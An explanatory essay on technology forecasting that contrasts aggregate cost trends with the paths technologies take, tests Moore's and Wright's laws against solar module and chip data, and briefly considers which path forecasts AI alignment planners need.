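# Predictable technology trends, unpredictable paths, and planning for AI alignment

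## What separates a trend forecast from a path forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict how machines, materials and methods will develop. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) includes in its definition a technology's "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" (how fast it spreads among users). People have made such forecasts for more than a century, but the organised discipline developed after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Some forecasters ask panels of experts, while others plot past measurements of a quantity against time and extend the line.

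The Council's list mixes performance, which is usually a number that can be measured every year, with invention and characteristics, which are events and details. An *aggregate trend* is how one summary quantity, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity, changes over time, whatever methods produce the change. A *path* is the particular way that trend comes about: when the steps happen, which design wins, who builds it and how it reaches its users. The two best-known formulas for extending trends use only summary quantities and have no term for the design or the manufacturer. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and under Wright's law by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

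The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that people can foresee technology trends far better than the paths technology takes. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) offered to estimate the cost of computing in 2010, or of reading one base pair of DNA in 2012. But in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he lists "which project, company or technical standard will prevail in the marketplace" as unpredictable. Testing his strong thesis requires clearer definitions of a trend, a path and a success than his wording provides.

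A trend forecast can also predict a summary number correctly and still tell a buyer little about the product, because the number leaves out information. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and no single number captures them all. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges this limit, and uses the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it allows comparison across many technologies. The paper also notes that the unit itself can change. For example, a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades.

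### One forecast, six claims

Suppose someone in 2026 forecasts that within ten years desalination will be cheap enough to change farming in dry countries. Most forecasts in ordinary speech look like this. Suppose also that desalinated water from new plants costs an average of $1.00 per cubic metre in 2026 (all the figures are invented). The forecast contains one trend claim and five path claims.

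| Kind of claim | The desalination forecast, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Aggregate trend | The average cost at new plants will fall by about 5% a year, to $0.60 per cubic metre in 2036. |
| Path: timing of a named step | The first commercial plant with graphene membranes will open before 2031. |
| Path: design | Most of the capacity built in 2036 will push seawater through membranes rather than boil it or use electric fields. |
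| Path: leading actor | The company that builds the most capacity in 2036 will be Chinese. |
| Path: route into use | Farms will buy surplus water from city utilities rather than run plants of their own. |
| Path: shape of change | The fall will be gradual, with no single year accounting for more than a quarter of it. |

A trend forecast can be right when the path forecast is wrong, and vice versa. If an electrical process displaces membranes in 2032 and the cost of water still reaches $0.60, only the trend forecast is right. If membranes keep their place but energy gets more expensive and water still costs a dollar, only the path forecast is right. Gwern Branwen explains the logic in the essay *Technology Forecasting*. When any of several methods could reach a goal, the goal fails only if all of them fail, so showing that one method will stall does not show that the goal is out of reach.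 Branwen allows an exception when every method depends on the same difficult step, because doubts about that step are then also doubts about the goal.

A date can be part of a trend forecast or a path forecast. If the average cost falls by 5% a year, it drops below $0.70 around 2033, a date calculated from the trend alone. The opening date of the first graphene plant is a path forecast, because it can't be calculated from the cost figures. Even dates calculated from a trend are sensitive to its rate. If the cost falls by 4% a year instead of 5%, it is $0.66 in 2036, a modest miss, but it reaches $0.70 nearly two years later than forecast.

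Shape is awkward for a different reason. It concerns the same quantity as the trend but adds the course between the endpoints. A cost that stayed at a dollar until 2035 and then plunged would match the 2036 figure as well as one that fell steadily, but a government that had to decide on canals in 2030 would have faced higher costs for longer with the late drop.

### When a forecast has held

Almost any forecast can look right to someone who wants it to, so a stricter test is needed. The forecaster must name the quantity and set a horizon (the date of the comparison) beforehand, and must give an error band (a range with a stated probability of containing the result). The forecast must also be more accurate than a guess that took less effort.

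The first two parts stop people from choosing the measure after seeing the outcome. On the third, Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a single predicted number is of limited value unless it is very accurate, and can be dangerous when planners take it too seriously. Their forecast for solar modules is a distribution, with a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Costs tend to change by percentages, so a sensible range is defined by a ratio. For the water, the forecast might give an 80% chance that the cost lies within a factor of 4/3 of $0.60, or between $0.45 and $0.80. Nagy and colleagues measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half the true cost.

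Suppose the cost in 2036 turns out to be $0.78, which is inside the band. The forecast will have missed by a factor of 1.30, but a guess in 2026 that the cost would stay at $1.00 would have missed by slightly less, a factor of 1.28. The forecast therefore fails the fourth part of the test.

The fair baseline for judging a forecast depends on who made it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, suggests a poll of educated people or a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. An expert who predicts a cost by studying the industry should be more accurate than the extrapolation, which should be more accurate than assuming no change.

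Path claims need the same parts in a different form. "The largest builder will be Chinese" is either true or false, so a probability takes the place of the error band, and we learn very little from a single such claim. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the stated confidence was 50% and badly if it was 90%. A common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

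Path forecasts are harder to compare against a baseline guess than trend forecasts are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long tournaments for political forecasters, gave each question a complete list of possible answers, so random guessing had a known success rate, such as one in three for a question with three options. Few forecasts about designs or companies come with such a list. A reasonable substitute is persistence, the guess that today's leading design or firm will still lead at the end of the forecast period.

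To avoid waiting decades for a result, researchers also run hindcasts, in which they give a method only the data up to some past year and score its forecast against what followed. A rule for extending a trend line is easy to test this way, thousands of times if the data allow, but a person's judgement about which design will win is not, because the person already knows which one did. Evidence about path forecasts therefore has to come mostly from forecasts that people wrote down at the time, and relatively few of those are usable.

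### Survivors and unscorable claims

Muehlhauser found that arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible are mostly anecdotal, with believers listing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing failures. Trends can be selected in the same way. Anyone who looks today for technologies with long, smooth records of improvement will find them, because people no longer chart the ones that stalled. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on the LessWrong forum, raises the suspicion that Kurzweil chose his curves this way. When a reader asked for counterexamples, a reply under the review cited transport, where decades of very rapid progress were followed by about four decades with little or none.

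Even careful studies can select technologies by how they turned out. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They explain that they wanted to study technologies that improve, and they report that their basic results do not depend much on which series they include. But they judged improvement on each complete series, so a forecaster near the start of one could not have known whether it would qualify. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten unbroken years of figures, which excludes a technology that failed after four.

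Trends that have not yet broken pose a related problem. Another LessWrong post, *Technological Forecasting*, notes that exponential growth is indistinguishable from the early part of an S-curve, which rises just as steeply before it flattens towards a ceiling. The only real protection is to set the rule for choosing trends before looking at how they turned out, and then to include the failures in the count.

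Vagueness causes a different problem, because it leaves no clear way to check whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser collected old forecasts, some precise and some vague. One from 1972 predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurements can check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define how accurate "reliable" was. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of people or billions, and the date it came true shifts by decades depending on the reading. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check without the right records. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which started counting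 at 15.

Path claims are harder to define precisely than trend claims, because terms like "leading company" have no standard unit the way costs do. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* defines a leading AI lab as one that, within the last two years, has trained a system with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time. Forecasts that use this definition can be scored, but only while somebody keeps public records of training runs, and many labs can qualify as leading at once. "Human-level AI" is even harder to define, and Sempere's fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin counts at least five competing definitions.

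So comparing the track records of trend and path forecasts would be misleading on its own. If most surviving trend forecasts are worded precisely enough to score and most path forecasts are not, a reader could mistake vague wording for evidence that paths are unpredictable. A generous judge could make the opposite mistake and count every vague path forecast as roughly right.

### What AI planners want to know about paths

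AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. Today these systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict text and then to act on instructions. A *paradigm* is the basic way of building and training AI at a given time. Today's paradigm combines LLMs with reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

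A safety planner might care about more than a model's overall ability. Current LLMs commonly write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, in words that a person or another program can read. The philosopher Toby Ord regards this as an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, according to the summary of an August 2026 interview by Rob Wiblin. Two systems could score the same on every test of ability even if one reasoned in legible sentences and the other in internal numbers that nobody can interpret. A trend in ability would not distinguish them, but a plan that relies on reading the model's reasoning would work only on the first.

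Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is explicit that its plan depends on the path AI development takes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. The researchers consider it infeasible to reduce the risks without a basic model of how developers will build AI, and they list five assumptions. The first is that learning and search, using ever more computing power and data, will remain the dominant approach. If progress within that approach stalls, they expect their plan to fail fairly gracefully, since the danger would shrink too, but if another approach replaces it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

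A second assumption leaves the timing open. Two more concern the shape of change. One is that steady inputs will not produce large, sudden jumps in ability, and the other is that progress could accelerate once AI automates research. Both matter for *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a slow and smooth takeoff leaves time to find and correct mistakes. The remaining assumption, that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans, is a trend claim.

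None of the five names a leading actor, but Ord considers the point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. If AI transforms the world as early as 2028, he expects the main companies and technologies to be much the same as now. By 2035 both could have changed, so he advises less enthusiasm for safety work tailored to today's specifics. How a system comes into use also matters, because outsiders can test one released as a public product but may not even know about one that its developer first uses in-house.

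Ord's essay also shows how little a forecast conveys when it gives only a year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Quoting only the most likely year would be "discarding the error bars", which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a common mistake.

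Not every planner needs a path forecast. The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions, and by that standard an accurate one can be useless. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, forecasting questions about AI have rarely been tied to a decision; one tournament included a question on how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. A team choosing whether to develop ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors can rely largely on the expectation that ability will keep rising. A team about to spend three years on tools for reading chains of thought needs a path forecast, because the tools will only be useful if future systems have a design that produces readable chains of thought.

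## How accurately technology trends can be extrapolated

Each of the two laws for extending trends fits on one line. Moore's law, in its general form, is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

where p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years, p₀ is the cost at the start and e is about 2.718. The letter μ stands for the *drift*, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.12 means that the cost falls by about 11% a year.

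Wright's law replaces the calendar with output:

p(Z) = p₀ × (Z/Z₀)^ω

Z is cumulative production (every unit made so far), Z₀ is its value at the start, and the exponent ω is negative when cost falls with experience. Theodore Wright proposed the relationship in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacture. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at −0.38 for solar modules, which are finished panels before installation. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore cuts the price by 23%.

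Both formulas give a single number with no error band. Supplying the band takes a model of how costs stray from the trend.

### Putting an error band on a trend

Forecasters usually fit Moore's law as a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost and n(t) is a random shock that averages zero over the years. If costs varied around a fitted line, they would soon return to it after a bad year, but in a random walk the shock stays and the next year's change starts from the new level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches.

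To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and use the result as the drift. The steps in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs: it is the difference between their logarithms, divided by m. They then start from the latest cost and extend it at that rate for τ years. The expected squared error of this forecast, on the logarithmic scale, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

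| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the solar example below |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Horizon: the years between the last known cost and the target date | 12 |
| m | Number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift | 40 |
| K | Typical size (standard deviation) of the yearly shocks | 0.153 |

The first term in the brackets, τ, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, because even a small mistake in the drift adds to the forecast's error every year. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the expected error comes from misjudging the drift. With 33 past changes, they are 20 and about 12.

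Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies. They gave the method six years of costs, forecast every later year in the record, then moved the window forward by a year and repeated this. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. Raw errors aren't comparable across technologies, because prices fell at very different rates, about 39% a year for transistors and 2% for aluminium. So they divided each error by the size that the formula predicts for it. If all the technologies follow the same kind of random walk, with only the drift and the shocks differing, the rescaled errors should follow one distribution whatever the technology or horizon. This should be a Student distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, because K is estimated from a few data points.

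The errors collapsed only after an adjustment. With independent shocks, the model predicts squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They set the strength of this carry-over, θ, at 0.63 because that value reproduced the observed errors, whereas averaging separate estimates for the technologies gives only about 0.25. The width of the band is thus partly fitted to the errors it is supposed to predict. The growth of the errors with the forecast horizon is better evidence, because one value of θ had to match twenty horizons, and there might have been no value that did.

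The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many cover overlapping years of the same series. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by generating artificial datasets with the same overlaps and checking how much the results varied by chance. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted, but few records were long enough to test this well.

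### Solar modules from 2013 to 2025

A solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. With a drift of −0.12 a year, the 2025 forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.12 × 12), or about $0.19 in 2013 dollars.

The error formula gives a squared error of 0.153² × (12 + 144/40), or about 0.37. For horizons and records this long, the carry-over multiplies the squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Lafond and colleagues put θ at 0.23 for this kind of forecast, which raises the squared error to about 0.52 and the standard error to 0.72. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about four. The forecast is $0.19, with a band from about $0.05 to $0.80.

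PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), a trade-press account of the solar industry's technology roadmap, gives a module price of about $0.09 at the end of 2025. US prices overall rose roughly 37% between 2013 and 2025, so the module price is about $0.066 in 2013 dollars, which is inside the band. This result does not depend much on the inflation figure, because overall prices would have had to nearly double to push the module price below the band's lower edge.

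The actual price was close to the lower edge of the forecast band, however. The central forecast was too high by a factor of about three, and the model assigned only about a 7% probability to a price that low or lower. Still, the extrapolation was much more accurate than guessing in 2013 that modules would stay at $0.82, which would have missed by a factor of more than 12. But the forecast was of limited use to a planner because the band runs from a collapse in price to almost no change.

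The forecast may also benefit from hindsight, since Lafond and colleagues published their drift in 2017 and may have based it partly on prices from after 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 from data that ended in 2013. That drift gives a 2025 forecast of $0.25 and, with their larger θ, a band from about $0.05 to more than $1.20. The reported price still falls inside the band, again near the bottom.

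Most of the forecast error seems to be recent. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical module cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The drift of −0.12 gives $0.25 for that year. PV Tech attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, so the 2025 price may partly reflect what manufacturers had to accept in a glut. But the 2023 and 2025 figures may not measure quite the same thing, and prices vary by market. PV Tech lists a median price of $0.30 in July 2026 for modules assembled in the United States.

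A trend is more useful when its drift is large relative to its shocks. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Their method would forecast a fall in cost of about 150-fold over ten years, with a band from roughly 15-fold to 1,500-fold. The band is wider, as a ratio, than the one for solar modules, but even its pessimistic end is a large improvement.

### Time against production

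Moore's law is easier to apply than Wright's because it doesn't require a production forecast. Nagy and colleagues tested whether it is also less accurate by running hindcasts with six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind and did worse mainly at long horizons. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

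The economist Devendra Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then time and cumulative production carry the same information, and ω equals μ/r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate μ at −0.121 and r at 0.318, which gives −0.38, the same exponent they found by fitting Wright's law directly. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly production doesn't, because one bad year hardly changes the total.

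Lafond and colleagues tested 51 technologies and, like Nagy and colleagues, found Wright's law only slightly ahead. Their test favoured Wright's law because they supplied the true future production in every hindcast, which a real forecaster would also have had to guess. They note that an earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept spreading at current rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible rates of construction.

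Which of the two laws is right matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidize a technology. A subsidy brings the cheap product sooner if production itself lowers costs, but if costs fall with time regardless, it only buys more units early, at high prices. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cost and production as well established but the causal link as unproven. Good hindcasts can't settle the question while both laws make nearly the same predictions.

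### Experts, energy models and simple extrapolation

The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask people who know the technology. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies, using forecasts of 2019 costs made in various earlier years. The ranges extrapolated with Moore's or Wright's law contained the observed costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the study, adds that the extrapolated medians were closer to the observed costs than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies.

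The test was small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years. A single change in energy markets could have decided most of the comparisons. The researchers warn against concluding that extrapolation is generally better. Extrapolation also wasn't especially accurate, since both approaches gave medians above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies.

Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. They suspect that vested interests and a tendency to follow other experts bias such forecasts, but they would still use expert opinion alongside the statistical method.

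Elaborate models are no more reliable than experts when their assumptions are too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020, produced by nine teams that build economic models of energy and climate. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many of these models set a minimum cost, and real solar costs repeatedly fell below such minimums. The modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts, which is a fair defence, but climate policy relies on them. A simple Wright's law forecast from 2010 predicted 2020 costs far more accurately than any of these projections.

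Young technologies are hard to extrapolate because they have little historical data. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) studies electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Applying Wright's law to them requires deciding whether European factories gain experience from production in China, and whether experience with one design carries over to another. Atouife and Jenkins find that different plausible answers lead to widely different cost forecasts. Way and colleagues' hindcasts were less accurate for electrolysers than for solar, wind and batteries, although the wide uncertainty bands reflected this.

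Experts may be more useful here if they are asked instead about a technology's components. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a component is and how much it must be altered for each customer, then matched the ratings to the learning rates of older technologies. In checks on wind and two kinds of solar power, the method's projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

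### Flat, rising and broken trends

Some technologies show no long-term fall in price. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended up near its 1890 level. Miners got much better at finding and extracting coal, but they also used up the easy deposits. Extrapolation still works reasonably well in such cases, because an estimated drift near zero produces a forecast near today's price.

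The cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three over the period Farmer and Lafond show, and they estimate its drift at +0.13 a year. A forecaster would have predicted rising costs from that drift, but falling costs from the assumption that a new technology must get cheaper with experience.

Aircraft speed is a harder case for extrapolation, because it rose for decades before it stopped. Excluding rocket planes, the official speed record for a crewed aircraft rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, or about 4.3% a year. Another 50 years at that rate would put the record at about 28,000 km/h in 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but the 1976 record still stands. Top passenger speeds fell when Concorde retired in 2003, and today's airliners cruise no faster than the jets of the 1960s.

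The error formula only partly accounts for this kind of break, because it treats the drift as uncertain but constant. Farmer and Lafond say that their data include several changes of trend, that the measured errors already reflect them, and that such breaks are neither large nor common enough to ruin forecasting. However, their finding is about costs rather than measures of performance such as aircraft speed. Aircraft makers kept improving other things, such as fuel use, after airlines stopped paying for speed.

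The decline in a total cost can also slow even when the cost of each part keeps following the same trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the price of building solar and wind power into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation, permits and wiring. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data.

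Suppose that a wind farm's turbines and its other costs each start at $700 per kilowatt (invented figures, but within the real range), and that turbines get 4% cheaper each year while the other costs stay fixed. The total falls by 2% in the first year. After 25 years the turbines cost about $250, and the total is falling by only about 1% a year and can never drop below $700. By this logic, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and then level off near $35. They argue that bigger turbines generate power more cheaply but are harder to install, while solar panels have stayed much the same size, so installing them benefits from routine.

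The cost floor for wind deserves suspicion because earlier cost floors fared so badly. Unlike those floors, which came from modellers' sense of what was plausible, it comes from measured costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer also checked it by leaving out the latest years of data and forecasting them. It still assumes that nobody will find a cheaper way to put up a large turbine.

Technologies can also improve faster than their past trend. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launch costs, finds a close fit to Wright's law but also faster learning since about 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost per kilogram in orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the total mass launched keeps growing at its 2010 to 2025 rate of 13.3% a year, though the study also tests growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years. When a trend accelerates, a forecaster has to choose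 which part of it to extend, and the formula for the forecast error doesn't show which part is right.

### Whether the datasets favour successes

A remaining objection is that researchers tested extrapolation on technologies that had already succeeded. It has some force, because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly. They repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the remaining 53, and the errors grew in the same pattern. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few technologies, but it doesn't answer the objection, because every random half still consisted entirely of technologies that had improved.

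Lafond and colleagues concede that their dataset probably has "a strong sample bias" because they took the series from published experience curves. About three quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw materials for many chemicals far more expensive, so a hindcast on them leaves out the years when the trend might have broken.

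Only some of the missing technologies would count against extrapolation. The method would have forecast the price of coal about as well as any method could, by predicting almost no change. It would have done worse on technologies that improved for ten years and then stalled or reversed, because the early drift would have misled the forecaster. Farmer and Lafond's exclusion rule tends to remove the worst of these cases, so errors across all technologies are probably larger than the published ones, though nobody can say by how much without a sample chosen in advance.

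Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority" of technologies, and that only a select group improves exponentially. Farmer and Lafond mention an examination of more than a hundred minerals, in which no price changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. So technology in general does not get steadily cheaper, but a technology that has improved at a steady rate for a couple of decades usually keeps improving at about that rate.

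Forecasts published before the outcome best answer the objection, because no one could have dropped the failures afterwards. The solar forecasts from 2010 and 2013 meet this test, and both did far better than assuming no change. But they cover only one technology, which the researchers picked after its price had already been falling for decades. There is also less independent evidence than there are papers, because Farmer is an author of five of the studies discussed here, and Way, a co-author of one of those, also worked on the comparison with experts.

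The selection problem matters most when judging a technology with little history. Wright's law with a typical learning rate gives a forecast of falling costs for almost any technology, including a new nuclear reactor. If a technology has no record of its own, the sensible starting guess is that its costs will stay about where they are, as most technologies' costs do.

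## Chips and solar panels that met the trend by unexpected designs

Hindcasts can't test forecasts of designs, but engineers and market analysts at the time wrote down forecasts of both totals and designs for computer chips and solar panels, with dates and figures. The totals mostly matched or beat the forecasts, while several favoured designs failed or arrived more than ten years late. However, clock speed stopped rising after decades of steady growth, and engineers foresaw some new designs years ahead.

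### Transistor counts since 1965

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many connected components, mostly transistors (tiny electrical switches). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, used cost to forecast how many components a chip would carry. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling every year, so he forecast 65,000 by 1975. He later called this "a wild extrapolation", according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.

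Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the number had roughly doubled every year, as he had forecast. The match is a little loose, because the 1965 forecast was about the cheapest size of chip and the 1975 graph shows complex chips.

Moore also worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had fit 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip, out of a total of about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of 100 came from layouts that wasted less space, and Moore thought better layouts could add at most another factor of four. Area and finer lines alone had doubled the count about every 1.7 years. He forecast that by about 1980 the count would double every two years instead of every year.

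That rate held for about 50 years. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* starts from Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that count every two years gives 54 billion in 2020, when Nvidia launched a chip with that many. The table adds a 1995 count from the Computer History Museum's *1965* and a 2024 count from PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025).

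| Year | Chip | Doubling every two years from 1971 | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Intel Pentium | 9.4 million | Nearly 5 million |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 54 billion | 54 billion |
| 2024 | Nvidia B100, whole package | 218 billion | 208 billion |
| 2024 | Nvidia B100, each piece of silicon | 218 billion | About 104 billion |

Moore's original rate of doubling every year, starting from 65,000 transistors in 1975, gives about 40 million times too many in 2020, although Moore had only vouched for that rate for ten years.

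The last two rows of the table show why people disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. Nvidia's Blackwell processors join two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, as The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2024) explains. Nvidia has kept to the two-year rate if transistors are counted per package, but the number per die took about four years to double. One reason to join dies is that a standard printing machine can expose only 858 square millimetres at a time, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020). An anonymous website, *54 Years of Data* (2026), quotes Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, as saying in 2023 that doubling was taking closer to three years. PCIM, however, still considers the two-year rate intact.

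Moore was right about some designs and wrong about others. In 1965 he correctly expected silicon to remain the main material and optical printing to be fine enough for 65,000 components on a chip. He also suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems from separately packaged parts. But in 1975 his example of the densest possible layout was a memory chip based on charge-coupled devices, which pass packets of charge from one location to the next. Other memory chips soon displaced it, and charge-coupled devices were used in cameras instead. He also looked to electron beams and X-rays to print finer lines. Electron beams now draw the master patterns, but chipmakers still print the chips with light.

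### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. For decades, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without making chips hotter. Moore noticed in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster at the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule, now called *Dennard scaling*, in 1974.

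Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and lower its voltage V by the same factor. Its capacitance C, which determines how much charge moves in each switch at a given voltage, also falls by a factor of s. Switching the transistor once takes energy proportional to C times the square of V.

| Quantity | Change | With s = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage and capacitance | 1/s | × 0.71 |
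| Energy per switch (C × V²) | 1/s³ | × 0.36 |
| Switching speed | s | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | × 0.51 |
| Area per transistor | 1/s² | × 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | None | × 1 |

Each generation fit twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 40% faster with no extra heat. Most of the power saving came from lowering the voltage. According to Keast (2006) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the drop from 5 volts to 1 volt alone cut power 25-fold.

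Voltage couldn't keep falling, however. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and designers have to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. Its leakage current rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold, and Dennard had warned in his paper that shrinking the transistor doesn't change this rate. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, power per unit area doubles each generation.

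The chip industry had a shared plan for such problems, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked 15 years ahead. Until the 2000 edition, it projected that maximum clock speed would double with each generation of chips. Faster transistors would contribute a factor of 1.4, and splitting the work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle, would contribute another 1.4. Kahng (2002), who headed the roadmap's design group, said in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a talk on the 2001 edition, that this splitting was close to its practical limit. From then on, clock speed could increase in the long run only as fast as transistor speed.

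| Edition | Long-run growth in clock speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | Doubling per generation | Quicker transistors and shorter steps |
| 2001 to 2005 | About 17% a year | Quicker transistors only |
| 2007 | About 8% a year | A power limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011 | About 4% a year | Leakage in the transistors themselves |

The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected that clock speed would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 5.2 GHz in 2005, and then by about 17% a year to 28.8 GHz in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4 GHz, so the projection was about seven times the real speed. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz, which at 8% a year would reach 9.4 GHz by 2016, still more than twice the real speed.

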